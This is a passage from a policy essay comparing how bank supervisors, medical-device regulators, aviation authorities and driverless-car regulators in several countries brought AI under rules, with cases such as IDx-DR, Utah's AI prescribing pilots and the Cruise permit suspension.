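SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it sets expectations rather than rules. But the PRA's binding rules require firms to manage risk effectively, and a firm that ignored SS1/23 would struggle to show that it was doing so. The PRA could then send in outside experts at the firm's expense or make the firm hold more capital. Having to hold extra capital is painful but not catastrophic, so a supervisor can plausibly threaten it over a badly managed model.

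Two other supervisors issued AI guidance for finance in 2026. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wrote guidance for the institutions it licenses. A 2025 law had raised the maximum fine it can impose to 1 billion dirhams (around $270 million), but it too chose guidance over regulation. Contrary to the hypothesis, South Korea's binding duties on AI came from the legislature, in the AI Framework Act, while its financial authorities issued only voluntary guidelines.

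### Similar powers, different choices

The main documents compare as follows.

| Supervisor | Issued | Applies from | Generative AI | If a firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | April 2026 | April 2026 | Left out | No criticism for that alone, but action is possible over unsafe practices or breaches of law |
| OSFI, Canada | September 2025 | May 2027 | Covered | No penalty in the text, but OSFI can hold it against the firm |
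| MAS, Singapore | October 2026 | October 2027 and October 2028 | Covered | No offence or civil penalty, but it may affect MAS's risk assessment |
| PRA, United Kingdom | May 2023 | May 2024 | Covered by the definition | No direct penalty, but the PRA can act under its rules on risk management |

All of these bodies can inspect banks, restrict what they do and punish them. Yet the American agencies took generative AI out of their guidance at about the time that Canada and Singapore were bringing it into theirs. A supervisor's powers make an AI rule possible and probably easy to introduce, but they aren't enough to produce one unless somebody wants it.

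The supervisors' stated reasons do not settle why some wanted AI rules and others did not, because they start from the same fact, that AI is changing quickly. The American agencies conclude that generative AI should stay out of their guidance, while OSFI concludes that rapid progress makes model risk worse, so firms need stronger controls. In the statement that Tan reports, MAS speaks of managing AI risks while letting firms enjoy the benefits. It had also set up a task force with Singapore's bank association in July 2026 to deal with cyber risks from frontier AI models, which suggests that it did not regard fast change as a reason to wait.

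American banks had fifteen years of practice under the 2011 guidance, so perhaps they no longer needed detailed instructions, while Canadian insurers, for instance, did. This defends the American agencies fairly well on traditional models. It does not defend them on generative AI, where their stated reason was that the technology is new, not that banks had it under control.

Industry pressure probably explains part of the difference. The American agencies cite "industry feedback" among their reasons for the revision, and American banks had opposed treating guidance as binding since at least 2018. Singapore's finance industry was more supportive. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting stability and consumers. MAS reported "strong support" in the consultation, though specifically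 for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, which is the soft form the guidelines took. The guidelines were easier for firms to welcome because they cannot lead to fines and because a consortium of 24 firms, including banks and insurers, had helped MAS write the handbook on how to carry them out.

A supervisor that answers to a government keen on AI also has political reasons to regulate it lightly, whatever its legal powers. The OCC's November framework cites the October executive order and affirms the agency's support for "reasonable adoption" of AI. This is close to Capoccia's point that existing institutions can channel or delay reform as well as enable it.

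Bank supervisors have also been slower than the cost argument would suggest. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Canada's guideline will apply about four and a half years after that, and Singapore's will apply in full nearly six years after. Britain's principles took effect after about a year and a half, but the PRA had written them for models in general. There is no known penalty yet under any of these documents for misusing generative AI, which is unsurprising because two of them have not begun to apply.

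Banking therefore gives little support to the strict version of the hypothesis. None of the documents in the table is a binding rule. The European Union does have binding duties on AI credit scoring, but it put them in its general AI law. In the United States, the binding duty most relevant to an AI loan refusal dates from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for turning them down, whatever software made the decision, and it applies to lenders that have no bank supervisor as well as to banks. The bank and the unlicensed online lender in the earlier example would owe the rejected applicant the same explanation, although only the bank would also have an examiner asking who had tested the model.

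## Medical devices

Medicine has had binding rules on AI since at least 2018, without an AI statute, because new medical devices generally need approval before they are sold. A new diagnostic program generally stays off the American market until the FDA authorizes it, whereas a bank can keep using a new model unless its supervisor intervenes.

American law defines a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do, so software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device, just as a scalpel can. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk, but a new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), an order on heart-imaging software, explains that this default applies to any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, "regardless of the level of risk",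 until the agency moves it to another class.

Companies usually want to avoid class III because premarket approval is slow and expensive. If a similar device is already legally on sale, a company can file a 510(k) to show that its product is substantially equivalent. If nothing similar exists, it can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the new type of device in a lower class. The FDA has 120 days to decide. If it chooses class II, it writes "special controls", conditions that every later device of that type must also meet. Special controls are regulations, so they count as binding rules even under the strict version of the hypothesis.

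### How IDx-DR got through

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it goes undetected. IDx, a company in Iowa, built software to detect it in primary care clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the software as the first authorized device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

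IDx made its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera. Three expert readers graded those images by majority vote without seeing the software's answers.

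The trial produced usable results from both the software and the experts for 819 people:

| | Software found disease | Software found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Experts found none | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

The software detected disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent against a target of 85 percent. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5 percent against a target of 82.5 percent. About 27 percent of the people it referred did not have the disease.

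The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9 to 92.9 percent, so the true figure could have been below the target. Another 35 people had no complete expert grading, and if all of them had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. The FDA still accepted the evidence, reasoning that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening would give the software or a doctor another chance to catch a missed case. The software had also detected everyone in the trial with more advanced disease.

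The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, after 89 days, and wrote special controls for "retinal diagnostic software". The maker of any such device must:

- report its accuracy with confidence intervals, under the conditions in which clinics will use it;
- measure how much results vary with the user and the camera;
- provide a training program and test whether it works;
- have a protocol describing what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
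- warn on the label that the device does not screen for other diseases.

The controls specify what evidence a company must submit but set no minimum accuracy, so the FDA judges the evidence case by case. Because a later device must be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, IDx-DR's results probably serve as an informal benchmark.

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven later clearances under the same classification. Two were for newer versions of IDx-DR, and five went to three other companies, most recently iHealthscreen in July 2026. The FDA cleared the first competing device, EyeArt, in August 2020. It did not publish the controls in the federal rulebook until January 2022, in *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). A dataset that dated the rule by its publication would place it almost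 four years too late.

The FDA's rule was binding and specifically about an algorithm, unlike the model guidance that applied to banks at the time. It was also extremely narrow. It does not cover software that looks for skin cancer, for example, and the FDA has to deal with each new type of product when someone applies.

Enforcement is harder to see, because the FDA's main sanction is to refuse a product and it does not generally publish the 510(k) submissions it turns down. For devices already on sale, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page on retinal screening software lists one adverse event report, from 2025. These devices may rarely hurt anyone, or harm may go unreported, since a patient whose disease the software missed may not find out for years and may never connect the loss of sight to the screening.

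### Software that changes after clearance

Prior approval suits products that stay the same, but a company can retrain a model every month. If the FDA required a new submission for every improvement, patients might have to keep using an older, less accurate version. Without any new submissions, the product in use could soon differ from the one the agency examined.

In the United States, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes future changes to the device and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

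Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has clearance for retinal software with one camera and wants to add another. In its plan, the company commits to retraining the model on images from the new camera and testing it on 200 diseased eyes not used in training. It would also need to test healthy eyes to check for false alarms. The company may release the update only if the model detects at least 174 of the diseased eyes, or 87 percent. If the model detects fewer, the company has to keep working or make a new submission. It would also need a new submission to detect glaucoma, because the plan covers only the camera.

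Congress gave predetermined change control plans a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and applies to all three routes to market.

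An authorized plan is binding, even though the guidance is not. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan becomes part of the device's description, so the company must carry out updates exactly as specified. The FDA has also required such planning in a regulation. Caption Health applied in September 2022 to sell software that measures how well the heart pumps, and the FDA put it in class II in February 2023. The special controls for this type of software require makers to document planned changes, assess their risks and tell users what has changed. Caption Health applied three months before Congress passed section 515C, and the FDA had required a protocol for changes from IDx in 2018. The statute therefore seems to have confirmed and extended work the agency had already begun.

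The FDA was again slow to publish, and did not put the Caption Health controls in the federal rulebook until June 2026. Other countries are also taking up the idea of change plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, finalized principles for them in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

A plan works only for changes that the company can foresee and control. A company can reasonably do this for a retinal model it trains itself. It is much harder for a product built on a frontier lab's language model, because the lab may replace the model on its own schedule and the device maker may not know exactly what changed.

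### 1,614 devices and no chatbot

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. That was up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it finds devices by looking for AI terms in public summaries.

Few of these products went through a process like IDx-DR's. When the list had 1,247 entries, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent had come through the 510(k) route, which often relies on comparison with an older device and may not require a new clinical trial. The evidence behind FDA-authorized products therefore varies widely.

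None of the AI-based devices authorized by the FDA used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA is still working out how to review generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA not to use "device" for software outside the statutory definition.

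A company that wants to sell a generative AI medical device needs FDA clearance even though there is little guidance on how to get it, whereas banks could keep using generative AI after supervisors left it out of their guidance. The company's other option is to build a product that the FDA does not regard as a device.

### Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's medical law covering AI came about a year before its general AI law. The Digital Medical Products Act, which covers AI software used as a medical device, became law in January 2024 and took effect on 24 January 2025. The AI Framework Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

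That lead is short, and Korea still had to pass a medical statute even though the field had a supervisor. But it did not have to build an agency, because the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety already approved devices. The ministry had also started work on AI long before the statute, publishing guidance on AI devices in 2017 and approving the first one, which estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, in May 2018. Measured from that approval, the medical field's lead over the general law is more than seven years. Korea's financial authorities are powerful supervisors too, but they have issued only voluntary AI guidelines. The difference may be that medical devices need approval before they are sold.

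Japan dealt with software changes before the United States did. A 2019 amendment to its device law, in force since September 2020, lets a manufacturer have a plan for future changes confirmed and then notify the authorities of each change instead of seeking a new approval.

China's device regulator published criteria for reviewing deep-learning software in 2019, and in January 2020 it approved its first high-risk AI device, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans. It issued fuller guidelines in March 2022. These are not binding by themselves, but no company can sell a high-risk device in China without registration, so applicants have good reason to follow them.

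| Country | Device measure | Date | Broader AI measure | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Digital Medical Products Act | In force January 2025 | AI Framework Act | January 2026 |
| Japan | Plans for changes after approval | In force September 2020 | AI promotion law, without penalties | September 2025 |
| China | Review criteria for deep-learning software | Issued 2019 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 |

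The dates in all three countries fit the hypothesis. China fits it least well, because its early device criteria were guidance, while its later, binding rules on algorithms came from an internet regulator. Higher stakes could also explain the dates.

### The edge of the definition

The FDA can regulate medical software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for clinicians from that definition. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. One is that it must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, so IDx-DR still counts as a device. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

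In January 2026 the FDA issued two guidance documents that narrowed the range of products to which it applies medical device requirements. The agency had previously treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The second document, on wellness products, lets some wearables estimate blood pressure without clearance, as long as the maker does not offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment.

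In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The agency considered the feature an unauthorized medical device, and WHOOP disagreed. By January 2026 the statute had not changed, but the FDA was interpreting it more generously. A supervisor that can block products can narrow its own reach about as easily as a bank supervisor can soften its guidance.

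### Utah's prescribing pilot

American states control who may practise medicine, and the FDA controls medical products. In October 2026, Utah used its authority over medical practice to let an AI system write new prescriptions. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Nolla Health's system would prescribe acne treatments under physician oversight.

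Utah did this without passing a law on AI prescribing. Its existing law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the company had to ask for an exception, and the state could attach conditions to it. The result was a 12-month contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The state's AI office, created in 2024, cannot grant such an exception alone. The agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, so the AI office depends on an older licensing body for its leverage.

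The conditions loosen in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

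The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account. In this account, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10 percent. Before a pilot can leave the first stage, physicians must have agreed with the system at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system must never have missed a case it should have refused.

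Nolla's system can prescribe only listed topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. After a serious adverse event, autonomous prescribing pauses and a physician must again review every prescription before it is issued. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which is a much more credible threat than revoking a large bank's licence.

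An earlier Utah pilot shows that having a supervisor does not guarantee careful supervision. The pilot let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and urged the state to suspend it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

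The pilot continued, but with tighter terms. Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before physicians can step back. The state also removed two drugs from the list. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office does not say that the letter caused the changes to Doctronic's terms, but the letter seems likely to have contributed.

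It is unclear whether Nolla also needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device. The system works partly from photographs of the patient's face, so it would have trouble meeting the criterion on medical images. The agreement requires Nolla to obtain any federal permits it needs.

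### Chatbots that give health advice

A person can also upload a photograph of a rash to a general chatbot and ask what the rash is. The chatbot might give the same advice as Nolla's system, but it has no approved list of treatments, no physician checking its answers and no monthly report to the state. It also cannot send a prescription to a pharmacy, which is the main activity Utah's licensing law lets the state control.

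A chatbot's developer can usually stay outside device law by describing the product as a source of information. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can disregard a disclaimer if other evidence, such as advertising, shows a medical purpose. But that purpose is harder to show for a product that also writes cover letters and plans holidays than for one that only examines retinas. IDx had to run a 900-person trial for a product that answers one question about one disease, while a general chatbot can answer thousands of medical questions without any trial.

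This resembles the earlier comparison of a diagnostic program with a wellness app that gives nearly the same advice. IDx-DR, which had a supervisor, got a binding rule on accuracy testing in 2018, while the FDA has no equivalent rule for the chatbot. The comparison is imperfect, because a clinic may act directly on IDx-DR's result while a chatbot user can ignore the answer or ask a doctor. Still, the difference in risk looks far smaller than the difference in regulation.

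However, legislators can make binding rules without an existing supervisor. In 2025 Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots, which need no licence from the state. It limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. These duties came before the state's first prescribing pilot, and they are much easier to write than a test of whether a chatbot's advice is good.

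## Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation has strong supervisors, but they did not produce early AI rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft designs before airlines may carry passengers in them. Aviation authorities also license pilots, airlines and repair shops, and they can ground a fleet overnight. In September 2026, EASA was still working through comments on its first proposed AI rules, and the FAA was dealing with machine learning one project at a time. Both could wait because older rules already kept most machine-learning software out of the cockpit.

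### A ban that nobody wrote

A company that adds AI to a certified aircraft has to get the aircraft certified again. The regulations are short and general. They require that a system do what its maker intends and that its failures not create an unacceptable hazard. They do not forbid neural networks, but the company will have trouble proving that its system complies.

Suppose an aircraft must warn the pilot if the wheels are still up below 500 feet. Engineers turn this into a software requirement, then write and test a few lines of code that compare the altitude with the position of the wheels. An auditor can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. If a line serves none, somebody has to explain it, because it might do something nobody asked for.

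Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. That requirement is clear, but the network relies on thousands of numbers set by training, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the links between levels of requirements as "broken" in such systems. The agency expects its regulations to be adequate for AI that stops learning before it is installed on an aircraft, but it calls its existing software guidance "not adequate".

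The binding rule therefore already covers AI, but companies lack an accepted means of compliance, which is a method of proof that the authority has agreed to accept. Without one, a company cannot know how much evidence will be enough, and the system cannot be used on the aircraft until the authority is satisfied.

Testing alone cannot show that the most critical aircraft systems are safe enough. Authorities generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for N hours without failing, its makers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour, so they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate one in a billion. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years. For a less serious "major" failure, with a usual limit of around one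 in 100,000 hours, a hundred airliners could do it in one year. Because testing the most critical systems would take so long, authorities examine how engineers built the software instead of waiting to see how often it fails.

The FDA could accept some missed cases from IDx-DR because another screening 12 months later might catch them, but a landing system's errors can't be corrected at a later date.

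### Is the old method really inadequate?

Some American manufacturers think the authorities exaggerate the difficulty. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that current certification largely suits models that are fixed after training, and that regulators should hold AI to the same safety requirements as any other software doing the same job. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, made a similar case on a trade-show panel. Ford said that a trained model is frozen before installation and always gives the same output for the same input.

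That resolves the worry about software that changes in flight, which the FAA treats as a separate and much harder problem. It does not help much with the runway detector, because a camera almost never captures exactly the same image twice, so the detector's reliability depends on how the network handles images that nobody tested.

The bodies that write aviation's technical standards agree with the authorities. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint AI committee in 2019. The committee's gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. The 2026 research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also recommends new standards and certification processes.

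The committee's draft replacement covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting. The draft also excludes any function whose failure would be classed as worse than "major", so it would not cover a network that lands an airliner by itself. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, seven years after it started.

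The default ban has gaps. The FAA gives the example of ACAS X, a newer family of systems that warn pilots of possible collisions. Its designers used machine learning to develop weighted risk models, whereas the older system relied on scenarios that engineers had worked out. The learning took place before anyone installed the system, and it produced tables of numbers that engineers could check. A company has a better chance of approval if it can limit machine learning in this way.

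### The FAA negotiates

A company with a less straightforward system has to negotiate with the FAA. The agency writes an issue paper, which records what is unusual about the project and what evidence the agency wants. If existing regulations do not fit, the FAA can also adopt special conditions, which are binding requirements for that design. Unlike the FDA's special controls, these conditions do not automatically apply to later products of the same type. The FAA hopes that criteria developed for individual projects will eventually become common to all of them.

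Certification takes time even for modest products. To test the process, Collins started with software that calculates the best cruising altitude, a function aircraft already had. Ford said that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year and proved that it could be done.

Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images and points them out to the pilot of a small plane. Its American partner applied for a certificate in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Daedalean's published timeline shows an FAA issue paper in April 2022 and certification planned for 2023. That date slipped, and Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date.

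*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving its issue-paper process. The bill concerns electric air taxis and similar aircraft, some of which use machine learning. Joby, an air-taxi company, told the same panel as Ford that three functions in its autonomy software rely on machine learning.

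In its roadmap, the FAA promised more general documents. It scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo on AI for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars, which it usually uses to tell the whole industry what it will accept. None of these would be a new regulation, and it is unclear how many the agency has finished. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper for a conference that month, covered the agency's own use of AI to find safety risks and did not explain how a company could get a learned system certified.

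### EASA writes the general rules

EASA has taken the opposite approach and is trying to write a general framework before many products need it. It published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and its first concept paper, on AI that assists people, in December 2021. EASA based the paper on a W-shaped development process. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The W adds a middle part, where the developer must justify the training data and check what the model learned from it. Auditors can inspect this work in place of the missing link between requirements and code.

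A second roadmap followed in May 2023, and a second concept paper in March 2024. The agency ranks AI by the role it leaves to people, as EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. The second concept paper extended the guidance to Level 2. The draft third issue, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June 2026, extended it to Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

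Concept papers are guidance, but EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It did so partly because the EU's AI Act requires new aviation rules to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account. The proposal contains detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA intends to add generative AI and reinforcement learning later.

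Detailed specifications are not binding by themselves. They would get their legal force from a second proposal, planned for 2026, in which EASA would fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects ranging from pilot licences to ground handling.

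By September 2026, more than six years after its first roadmap, EASA had produced a great deal of guidance but no binding AI rule. Comments on the November proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, and the second proposal was still to come, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA will then have to consult on the second proposal, and the European Commission will have to adopt any changes to the regulations.

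### Late rules that would let AI in

Most of the AI rules discussed so far would restrict what firms can do. For example, a bank that may now use any credit model it likes would have to test the model first. EASA's rules would instead show aircraft makers how to get a neural network approved, which they can hardly do now. The purpose, according to the terms of reference, is to "enable the deployment of AI".

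Banks therefore use generative AI without specific rules while their supervisors hesitate, whereas EASA's hesitation mostly keeps learned software out of aircraft. That delay also has a downside, since EASA says some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit. But a cautious authority can tolerate it, because people seldom blame an authority for a crash that a missing product might have prevented.

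Because aircraft need approval, manufacturers also seem to want rules that give AI a route to it, as long as those rules do not bring heavier requirements. In 2022 an advisory committee asked the FAA for an AI roadmap to reduce uncertainty in the industry, and the agency accepts that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market. The Aerospace Industries Association wants new rules only where there are genuine gaps, and warns regulators against moving too quickly on their own.

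Whether aviation's rules came first depends on what counts as a rule. Aviation is behind both medical devices and the EU's general AI law if only dedicated AI regulations count. But the FAA had applied its older rules to AI by April 2022, according to Daedalean's timeline, four years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR and two years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

The result fits the narrower claim that existing supervisors bring AI under binding control early better than the claim that they write AI rules early. A supervisor with the power of prior approval may have less reason than others to write an AI rule, because it can refuse a product even if no such rule exists. In the cost model described at the beginning, a new restriction adds little benefit if existing rules already prevent most of the harm.

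Aviation regulators' control over AI ends roughly where certification ends. About 240 aviation professionals met at a forum in Brussels in the summer of 2026. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that AI already helps organisations analyse incidents, monitor operations and train staff. Much of that work happens on the ground and needs no design approval. Participants noted that such tools have no clearly defined approval pathway, and the report suggests introducing them in stages instead of waiting for one. Without an approval pathway, an airline cannot use a cockpit system but can still use a program that analyses incident reports, although a bad analysis could lead the airline to overlook a hazard.

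### California's permits

Road vehicles make a cleaner comparison, because two American authorities with different powers have overseen the same driverless cars on the same streets.

Federal law has no equivalent of the aircraft certificate for cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that new models meet the safety standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those standards cover things like brakes and airbags but include no test of whether software can drive. A company needs NHTSA's permission in advance only if its design departs from a standard. Amazon's Zoox, for example, got an exemption in August 2025 to demonstrate a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

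California requires approval for autonomous vehicles. A 2012 state law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for them, and its first testing rules took effect in 2014. Since April 2018 the department has had three kinds of permit: for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means use by the public. An applicant for deployment must describe where and when its cars can drive, certify that they can handle those conditions, submit test results and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

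California's DMV already licensed drivers and registered vehicles, so the legislature did not have to create an agency, but it did have to pass a statute. The department gained the power to stop a driverless car only through the new AI rule, so California is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears from the dates.

### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its deployment permit in September 2021. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed.

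On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown the video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October.

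On 24 October the department suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company could still test with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise also stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country, where California had no authority. Its chief executive resigned in November. By December 2024 Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits. That month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

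The Cruise case is good evidence that a licensing authority can enforce an AI rule quickly. The DMV took the cars off the road 22 days after the crash and 11 days after seeing the full video. But the case gives little reason to think that the threat of losing a permit makes a company candid, since Cruise had a great deal to lose and still did not give the department a full account. A permit that depends on an official's confidence may even give a company more reason to hide bad news.

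In April 2025 the DMV proposed milder penalties, which would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending the whole permit. This is close to Braithwaite's pyramid, and to what the DMV had arranged informally after the crash with the fire engine. The same proposal would open the permit system to heavy trucks. A state law in force since July 2026 lets police officers report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV, because there is no driver to receive a ticket.

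### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA counts as a supervisor under the definition used here because carmakers must register with it and it can demand records, inspect vehicles and impose fines, although it has no licensing power. Starting in 2016, it offered companies only voluntary guidance on automated driving for several years. Its first binding measure aimed at the technology was a June 2021 order requiring more than a hundred named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

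The order shows how easily an existing supervisor can act. NHTSA needed no new statute because it already had the power to demand safety information, and it already knew which companies to write to. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. An amendment in force since June 2025 allows five days and removes the requirement to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. The order sets no standard for how well a car must drive.

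If the reports point to a defect, NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall, which for software usually means an update. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. It had already taken its driverless cars off the road. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports had left out the dragging. Two months later, the company admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

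| | California DMV | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before driverless use | Yes, by permit | No, unless the design departs from a safety standard |
| First binding rule on automated driving | 2014 | 2021 |
| Main tool after a crash | Restricting or suspending the permit | Investigation, recall and fines |
| Action against Cruise | Suspension after 22 days | Fine after about a year |

The dates support the hypothesis, because only one of the two authorities could withhold permission, and it had binding rules seven years before the other. The comparison of speed is not entirely fair, since NHTSA had little reason to hurry once the cars were off the road. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, is a better test of the recall system. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles, and Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December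 2023. Drivers could still use Autopilot during those 28 months.

California's autonomous-vehicle permits cover cars that can drive without a person watching. Tesla could sell Autopilot in the state without a permit because drivers using it are supposed to watch the road. NHTSA's weaker system did cover Autopilot, starting the day the crash-reporting order took effect.

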